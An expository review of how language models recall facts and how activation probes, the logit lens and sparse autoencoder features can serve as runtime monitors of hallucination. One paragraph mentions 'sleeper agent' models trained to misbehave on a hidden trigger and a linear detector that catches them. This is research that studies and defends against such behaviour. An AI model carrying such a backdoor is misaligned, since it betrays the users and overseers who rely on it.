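# Reading a Language Model's Factual Beliefs During Inference to Judge Whether Its Recall Can Be Trusted

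## How a language model recalls a fact and how its activations are read

A language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next piece. Unless it is connected to a search tool, it answers factual questions from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. This internal retrieval is usually called recall. Recall sometimes fails and sometimes returns the wrong fact, and the wording of the answer is equally fluent in either case. Fluent output that is factually wrong or unsupported is called hallucination.

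A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer. The reader sees only the answer, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record the activations. A runtime monitor reads them while the model generates text and outputs either a warning score or a decoded statement of what the model represents as true. Its purpose is to help the user decide whether to trust that particular answer.

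Judging whether a model's recall can be trusted requires distinguishing what the model has stored, what it is recalling at the moment, what it asserts, and what is true. Take the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which Honolulu completes correctly. The model has stored that fact if it can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, although a plain question may still fail to bring it out. Recall happens within a single run, and on this run the prompt may trigger the association between Obama and Chicago, which is also strong but gives a false answer here. The assertion is the text the model outputs. The truth depends on where Obama was born, not on anything inside the model. Because training text contains errors and facts go out of date, a model can store a falsehood, recall it easily and output it.

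A model can recall a fact and still give the wrong answer. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, factual questions in several languages and checked which word ranked highest at each layer of the network. The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct answer in English ranked highest about three quarters of the way through the network, but its equivalent in the language of the question never did.

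A monitor may be able to measure recall and perhaps storage, and it can read the assertion in the model's output. It has to infer whether the assertion is true, and that inference is only as reliable as the link between how well the model recalls a claim and whether the claim is true.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers.

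Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A layer runs many heads in parallel. The feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector to a larger size, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original size.

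Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds something to it, so that for the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, unroll the equation: the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that every earlier component has written. This is convenient for anyone who wants to look inside. One can separate the contribution of a single head or a single MLP, delete it, or swap in a value from another run, and then let the calculation continue.

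After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same conversion to a vector from a middle layer shows roughly which tokens that vector makes most likely. Lu and colleagues used this method, called the logit lens, to find the English answer in the middle of the network. The approximation is poor in the earliest layers.

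### The three-stage account

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of what happens during recall. It covers two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), each tested on about 1,200 fill-in-the-blank prompts.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) restates the account using the Obama prompt. In the early layers, the model enriches the vector at the last token of the subject, "Obama", until it encodes many of his attributes. In the middle layers, attention carries subject information to the last position of the prompt, the word "of", where the model predicts the next token. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute the prompt calls for and outputs "Honolulu".

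The original version includes another step, in which information about the relation ("was born in the city of") reaches the last position before information about the subject does. The vector there can then act as a query against the enriched subject. The information that then moves from the subject to the last position seems to be mostly the attribute itself.

The evidence for enrichment comes from examining the subject's vector and disabling the components that build it. Geva and colleagues took the fifty words that the logit lens ranked highest for the vector and measured the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last token of the subject, well above other positions. Setting the updates from ten consecutive early MLPs to zero lowered it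 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. This suggests that the early MLPs supply most of the attributes.

Attention knockout tests how information moves between tokens. Before a head turns its raw scores into weights, the experimenter sets chosen scores to minus infinity. This makes the corresponding weights zero, so the last position can no longer draw on those tokens. The knockout covered a window of nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, with the effect concentrated in earlier layers, which suggests that the relation arrives first.

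Extraction is the least clear-cut of the stages. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the prompts, the attention update at the last position favoured the model's final answer over every other word in at least one layer. That leaves nearly a third of correct answers without a clear moment at which attention extracted them. For MLP updates the figure was 31.3%. The attention heads do select the answer, since it ranked only about thousandth on average in the subject's own vector. They also depend on enrichment, because extraction fell by up to half when the experimenters patched in an early, unenriched copy of that vector.

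The model answered all of these prompts correctly, so the account describes only successful recall, whereas failed recall matters most for monitoring. Cheang and colleagues repeated the interventions on a newer model, LLaMA-3-8B. They separately corrupted the subject's vector, blocked attention from the subject, and corrupted the last position's vector, and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. The same components mattered for correct answers and for one large class of wrong ones.

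### What later work changed

The three stages are still a useful outline of recall, but the idea that a given fact has a particular location within them has changed.

This account needs correcting for some models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. In this older test, the experimenter adds noise to the subject's embedding so that recall fails, restores a single activation to its clean value, and measures how much of the correct word's probability returns. Restoring early MLPs had the largest effect in GPT and LLaMA models, while restoring early attention layers had the largest effect in Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A second test, which cut off the restored attention layers again, barely reduced the effect in the Qwen-based models. The two tests agreed only after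 the researchers set those layers' outputs to zero. The main examples are small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the results suggest that a monitor designed by studying one model family may read the wrong activations in another.

The larger revision comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), whose *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* examines the enrichment stage. They asked which layers must process the subject before the model can complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

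They first find the layer after which the subject needs no more processing, by copying its vector from a given layer into all the higher ones and checking whether the model still outputs "German". Then they try skipping layers below that point, replacing each skipped layer's activations with those from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer would be "English". If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layer was not necessary. They repeat this, always taking the longest skip that works, until they have a chain of layers in which none can be skipped. In a further search, they let the chain run past the usual end point to see whether the model could form the fact through a different chain. They ran all of these tests on 2,000 prompts per model.

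| Hochman and colleagues' averages | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed, main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps on the main path, embedding included | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer needed, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps on the alternative path, embedding included | 9.5 | 10.5 |

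Several layers, often with gaps between them, contribute to recalling a fact. For about four facts in five, a second set of layers, or path, can also recall it. For roughly a third of the prompts, the experimenters could splice the beginning of one path onto the end of the other and still get the right answer. They searched greedily and tried only two end points, so these figures probably understate the redundancy. The experimenters caution, however, that the alternative paths appeared under intervention, and that nobody has shown that a model uses them without it.

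The relation, the other half of the recall, is also spread out. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to tell from activations which of five relations, such as "child of", a model was about to complete. They read the activations at the position just before the second name. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier using the total output of attention was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Keeping each head's contribution separate raised accuracy to 91.1%, and using only what the heads drew from the last token of the first name lowered it to 64.6%. Much of the signal about the relation therefore reaches the recall position from elsewhere in the text, through many heads. This kind of classifier identifies the type of fact being recalled, but not whether the name that follows is correct.

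This makes it hard to judge recall from a single location. If a monitor checks one MLP layer at the end of the subject's name and finds no trace of the expected attribute, the model may still have assembled it from other layers. Finding the trace doesn't guarantee the correct answer either. When Hochman and colleagues passed only the finished vector from the end of the main path upward, with counterfactual activations in all the layers below, the correct answer failed to appear in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. The last position had evidently been drawing on intermediate versions of the subject as well.

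The residual stream is a better place to read than any one component because it contains the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The choice of layer still matters, since a reading at layer 8 of Llama would come after the main path has usually finished but well before the alternative one has. Reading at several layers, and at both the subject's last token and the prompt's last token, is the obvious precaution. The problem is milder if the alternative paths are inactive in ordinary use, but the main path still runs through several layers, and their number and spacing differ between models.

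### Linear probes and how to score them

The standard instrument for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property from them. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, $w$ is a vector of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the property is "this answer is wrong", $p$ is a warning score.

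For example, suppose the activation vector has only three entries, $h = (2, 1, -1)$, with weights $w = (0.9, -0.4, 0.5)$ and bias $b = -0.2$. The weighted sum is $1.8 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.9$. Adding $b$ gives 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same and takes negligible compute compared with running the model.

To train the probe, one puts a few thousand questions to the model, saves $h$ each time, and labels each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average of

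$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the label. This penalty grows steeply when the probe is confident and mistaken. The model's own weights stay as they were. The test uses questions that the probe has not met, preferably of a different kind from the training questions as well, since a probe can pick up on the topic or the format instead of the property.

A probe with thousands of weights and limited training data can also fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels, as a control task, and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. They call the difference selectivity. A probe's 90% accuracy is less impressive if the control probe reaches 80% on random labels.

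A detector's accuracy depends on its warning threshold and on the share of answers that are wrong. Most studies of detectors therefore report the AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Imagine a detector that has scored four wrong answers and ten correct ones:

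- wrong: 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.35
- correct: 0.70, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.33, 0.30, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05

Pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the ten correct ones gives 40 pairs. The errors at 0.92 and 0.81 score higher than all ten correct answers, the error at 0.64 scores higher than nine, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than six. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 35 of the 40 pairs, which is an AUC of 0.875.

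Someone who has to act on the warnings needs to limit false alarms, so a more useful number is the share of errors the detector catches at a tolerable false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that the detector wrongly flags. The literature calls the share of errors caught "recall", which is different from the recall of facts. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector above may flag one of the ten correct answers. The threshold can then drop to just above 0.55, and the detector catches three of the four errors, or 75%.

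Two detectors can have the same AUC but catch different shares of errors at the same false positive rate. A second detector might rank one error above every correct answer, one below a single correct answer and the last two below two correct answers. It would also rank 35 pairs correctly, giving it the same AUC of 0.875, but it would catch only half of the errors at the same false positive rate. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) follows good practice by reporting both AUC and the share of errors caught at a 10% false positive rate.

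### Decodable information and used information

A probe that passes these tests shows that the activations contain information about a property in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and researchers then call the property decodable. If a linear probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in some other form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

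A probe can decode information that the model does not use, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written into it and later layers may never use some of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those tokens for ones from another image did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there.

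The natural way to find out is to remove the information and see what happens. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, one deletes from the activation vector whatever lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and lets the model carry on. If its behaviour changes, the model was probably using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Given how much redundancy Hochman and colleagues found in factual recall, that is a live possibility for exactly the facts that a monitor is after.

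Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried a finer version of this on a probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements to judge true or false and told it to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned features, to break the probe's direction into parts. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely each one lined up with the probe and by how strongly the model's True/False output responded to small changes in that feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

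Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's output on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and random features 1%. The gap narrowed in a stricter test that ranked features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, where shared features flipped 12.2%, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1.0%. Probe-only features therefore still have a substantial effect on the output. The experiment covers a single model under an unusual instruction, but it shows that one cannot tell from a probe's weights alone which features drive the output.

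How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A warning score only needs to go up when answers are wrong. Barez and colleagues are otherwise strict about probes, but they accept them for detection. They cite a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the input. The detector picked out the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, and it was useful whether or not the model used the direction the detector read.

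The claim that a monitor reads a model's beliefs needs more evidence than a probe's accuracy. A belief, in the operational sense, is an internal state that represents a claim as true and helps determine what the model outputs and does. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the state represents the claim as true. Showing that the state also helps determine the output requires changing the state and seeing the answer change.

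## Facts a model has stored but fails to produce

Reading a model's activations for stored facts can add information only if the model has stored facts that its answers don't reveal.

### Stored facts and known facts

Researchers can measure the gap between what a model has stored and what it produces without looking inside the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on WikiProfile, a benchmark they built with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their running example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

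The model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. If $c$ answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

and the model passes the question if the grade is above 0.5. To test whether a fact is stored, the experimenters show the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would appear, about 116 words on average. The model either continues the sentence or answers a question about it. Passing one of these two tasks is enough for the fact to count as stored.

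A fact counts as known only if the model passes four questions about it without the Wikipedia text. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask for the item that comes later in the source (the club). Two reverse questions, also worded differently, ask for the item that comes first (the band). The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions.

The model answers the knowledge questions both with and without "thinking", the intermediate text it generates before its final answer. The storage tasks never allow thinking, because the model could then work out a fact it hadn't stored. The combinations give five profiles.

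| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them (the paper's results section gives 26% to 34%). Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the errors came from failed recall.

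The definitions make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, since passing one task out of two is easier than passing four questions out of four. If a model passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, independently, only 75% of the facts would count as known. But this cannot explain the pattern of failures. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reverse, so it failed to recall about one stored fact in six even on the easier kind. Changing the wording had no significant effect on any model.

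Rare facts are also much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the popular group but only 63.3% in the rare one. On the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the link between band and club in a form that works both ways.

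When models built for thinking thought before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Thinking helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. With it, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the facts. The facts take a single step to look up, so there is little to reason about. Thinking also made correct answers more consistent across samples, which rules out that it merely gives the model more varied attempts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps the model recall facts it has stored. They concede that inference could explain part of the difference in recovery between stored and unstored facts, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

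All of this evidence is behavioural and involved no reading of activations. It shows that the weights contain many facts that the answers omit. It doesn't show that a runtime monitor could detect those facts, because a monitor reads only the activations of the current run. If the question never triggers the association between the Boardwalk and Oasis, those activations may contain no trace of Oasis.

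### Supplying the first token

Some failures happen at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. On three English question sets, counting only answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving a random first token instead lowered every model's accuracy. The models could also correct many of these same errors without being given the token. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing, it answered 77% of these questions correctly in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 59% of all the questions it had originally got wrong.

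The first token also reveals part of the answer. If a model is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P", it can guess Paris without having stored the fact. The researchers therefore selected questions for which the right start was not among the model's likely first tokens. They compared the right start with a wrong one of the same type and similar probability, such as "L" for London. If the first token were only a hint, the model should continue both with equal confidence. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

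This preference is modest, and it doesn't hold when the alternative is the wrong answer the model was already going to give. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own wrong start usually led to a more confident continuation than the right start did, so someone choosing between the two by confidence alone would usually keep the error.

### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a probe on the activations can pick out right answers better than the model's own output probabilities can. They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. Suppose a question $q$ has a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and a scoring method $S$ assigns each answer a number. The knowledge score is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

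$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The full score $K$ averages $K_q$ over different wordings of the question, although the experiment used only one wording. The strict score $K^*$ is 1 if $K = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 if any wrong answer scores at least as high as a correct one. The calculation resembles the AUC, except that it compares answers to the same question.

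Three of the scoring methods are external, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities. The first uses the probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), shows the model a question with a proposed answer and takes the probability it gives to the option "correct". The internal method is a linear probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and answer together.

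Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show the difference. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
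| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders 3/8 of the pairs correctly. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so $K^*$ is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other methods.

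The full experiment used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, so they added it by hand. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its score was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama.

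P(True), which asks the model whether an answer is correct, was the best external method every time. Llama's gap is so small because P(True) recovers most of what the probe finds in that model. The case for reading activations is stronger for Gemma, and strongest for questions where sampling fails completely. On average, in 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

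The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the probe can rank it first only if someone adds it to the list. Missing answers like this limit how much the probe's ranking can improve accuracy. When each model chose its most likely token at every step, average accuracy was 21.2%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest generation probability raised it to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. With the missing reference answers added, choosing by probe score would have reached 32.0%.

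A probe can also rank answers well but give scores that work poorly as warnings. The probe estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and in the Volvo example its top-ranked answer scored only 0.465. A monitor that warned whenever the score fell below 0.5 would have flagged both correct answers along with the four wrong ones. $K$ compares candidate answers to the same question, whereas a monitor usually has only one answer to score and needs a threshold that works across questions.

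### How much of the knowledge is the probe's own

The comparison slightly favors the probe over the output probabilities, because only the probe was trained on labelled data. Its lead could reflect what it learned from those labels as well as what the model had stored.

The probe probably did not memorise the facts. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they also made sure that a person in one set did not reappear as someone's spouse in the other. Halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 made little difference, which suggests that the probe learned something general.

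That general pattern might be what right answers tend to look like. The correct answers in the training set all matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unusual output more likely. The reference answers that the researchers later added by hand came from the same database. A probe that merely gave higher scores to tidy database names would therefore do well on the questions where the model never generated the right answer. Wording can't be the whole explanation, since "Stellantis" is as tidy as any other name and ranked last. The paper reports neither a control with random labels nor a probe on a different model's activations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

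In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared models using probes that predict, from activations on the question alone, whether a model will answer correctly. For example, they trained one probe to predict Llama's success from Llama's own activations, and others to predict it from Qwen's or Gemma's. On factual questions, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, and on average two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time.

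The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On these questions, the probe on the model's own activations did better by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recall.

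This simpler probe therefore mostly picks up the difficulty of the question, and only a small part of its signal is specific to the model. Difficulty can't explain the *Inside-Out* result, because all the candidates there answer the same question. The general plausibility of an answer still could, and so could the strength of the model's recall. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect recall strength rather than truth. *Inside-Out* is good evidence that activations contain information about right answers that the output probabilities miss, but weaker evidence about how much of the measured gap is knowledge that the model itself had stored.

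### Right answers in the middle layers

Another approach is to look for the right answer in the model's internal computation when its output is wrong. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used facts that Llama 2 7B Chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. The right answers show that the model had stored these facts. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

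The researchers used the logit lens to track how likely the first token of the right answer was at each layer. In some failures, the token became about as likely in the middle layers as in successful runs, but later layers suppressed it. The MLPs near the end of the network contributed most to the suppression.

Suppression was the less common pattern, however. At the best layer for each relation, the right token ranked first in 31% of failures on average, compared with 78% of successes. In most failures, including the Barrow question, it never became prominent. The simplest reading is that recall usually failed before there was anything to suppress, although the lens can miss information that is present in another form.

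Jiang and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need the right answer. It tracks how the probability of the model's output token changes across layers. When the output is correct, this probability tends to jump in the middle-to-late layers, while a wrong token is often weakly present from the start. A classifier that used these probability curves was right 88% of the time for Llama 2 7B. The researchers split the data at random, so different wordings of the same fact could end up in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the result.

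Ruscio and Thompson (2026) repeated the search with stricter controls on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, has the same title as Sok and colleagues'. They called a failure readable if the correct answer's first token peaked higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind. With the logit lens, 23% to 42% of failures were readable. With a trained probe, 27% to 31% were, compared with 10% to 15% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels.

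The right answer is decodable in a substantial minority of failures, but it is hard to tell which ones. The logit lens, the trained probe and a corrected version of the lens all agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating any of these readings as a belief.

They also replaced the activations entering the last quarter of the network on failed prompts with those from a successful wording of the same question. The correct first token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question. This suggests that by that point the model had recalled something in the successful runs that was missing or weak in the failed ones.

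Strengthening the right token in the final vector to the level typical of successful runs made it the top-ranked token in 83% to 92% of failures. Readable failures were no easier to repair this way than the rest. Even after the edit, the model completed the full answer correctly in only 31% to 38% of failures. Both the edit and the readability test require the experimenter to know the right answer in advance. On a live question, a monitor would have to pick that answer out from everything else that the middle layers make likely.

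## Signals available before the answer begins

By the time a model starts to answer, it has computed activations for every token of the question. A monitor can read them at the last token of the subject's name or at the last token of the prompt. A warning at this point is useful because the software around the model can still decline the question or retrieve documents before the user sees anything. However, the monitor has no answer to check yet, so it can only predict whether the answer will be right.

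### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some activations depend on whether the model can recall facts about a name it has just processed. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with sparse autoencoders, the small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of learned features. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_j$, and the autoencoder computes how strongly it is present, $a_j(x)$:

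$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the number of active features and the difference between the sum and the original vector, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few features. Many of the features respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a sentiment.

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models to fill in facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names, and used the difference as its separation score. For example, a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They kept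 the features that separated known from unknown names in all four categories.

The features that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another is active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the made-up "20 Angry Men".

These features do not seem to be simply responding to unpredictable tokens, which tend to be more common in unfamiliar names. In a large sample of web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was (at most 0.07 in three models). The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. A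 monitor using only the unknown-name feature would have missed almost half of the titles in the Gemma models. Some titles may have occurred in the training data anyway, which would make the features look worse than they are.

These features also affect the model's behaviour. Experimenters steer a model with a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of their questions about unknown names. Removing that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reduce them.

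The interventions were about twice the length of the activation vector, and the results could be erratic. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, one of the players it had no correct facts about. At $\alpha = 400$ it replied that it could find no information about him. At $\alpha = 500$ it described him as a professional soccer player.

Part of the effect occurs in the extraction stage of recall, when attention heads carry attributes to the last position. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature lowers this attention, and steering with the known-name feature raises it. The evidence is weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the main unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

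Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of an upcoming error at the end of the prompt. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and compared feature activity before right and wrong answers. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the feature that best separated the two also activates on text about missing information, such as a news report that someone's condition "was not disclosed". Used alone to predict errors, this feature had an AUC of 0.73.

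### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximate copy built from 30 million features. They then traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested the resulting diagram by changing the features in the original model.

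Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. When the question is about a familiar person or topic, "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan and inhibited those features, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

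This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the "known" features from the Michael Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy and inhibited the "can't answer" group. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question.

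A monitor that checked only whether "known" features were active would not have flagged the Karpathy question. The features were weaker than for Jordan, so weak activation might still serve as a warning, but two prompts are too few to set a threshold.

The account is also incomplete. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Michael Jordan question, even though the diagram suggests it should.

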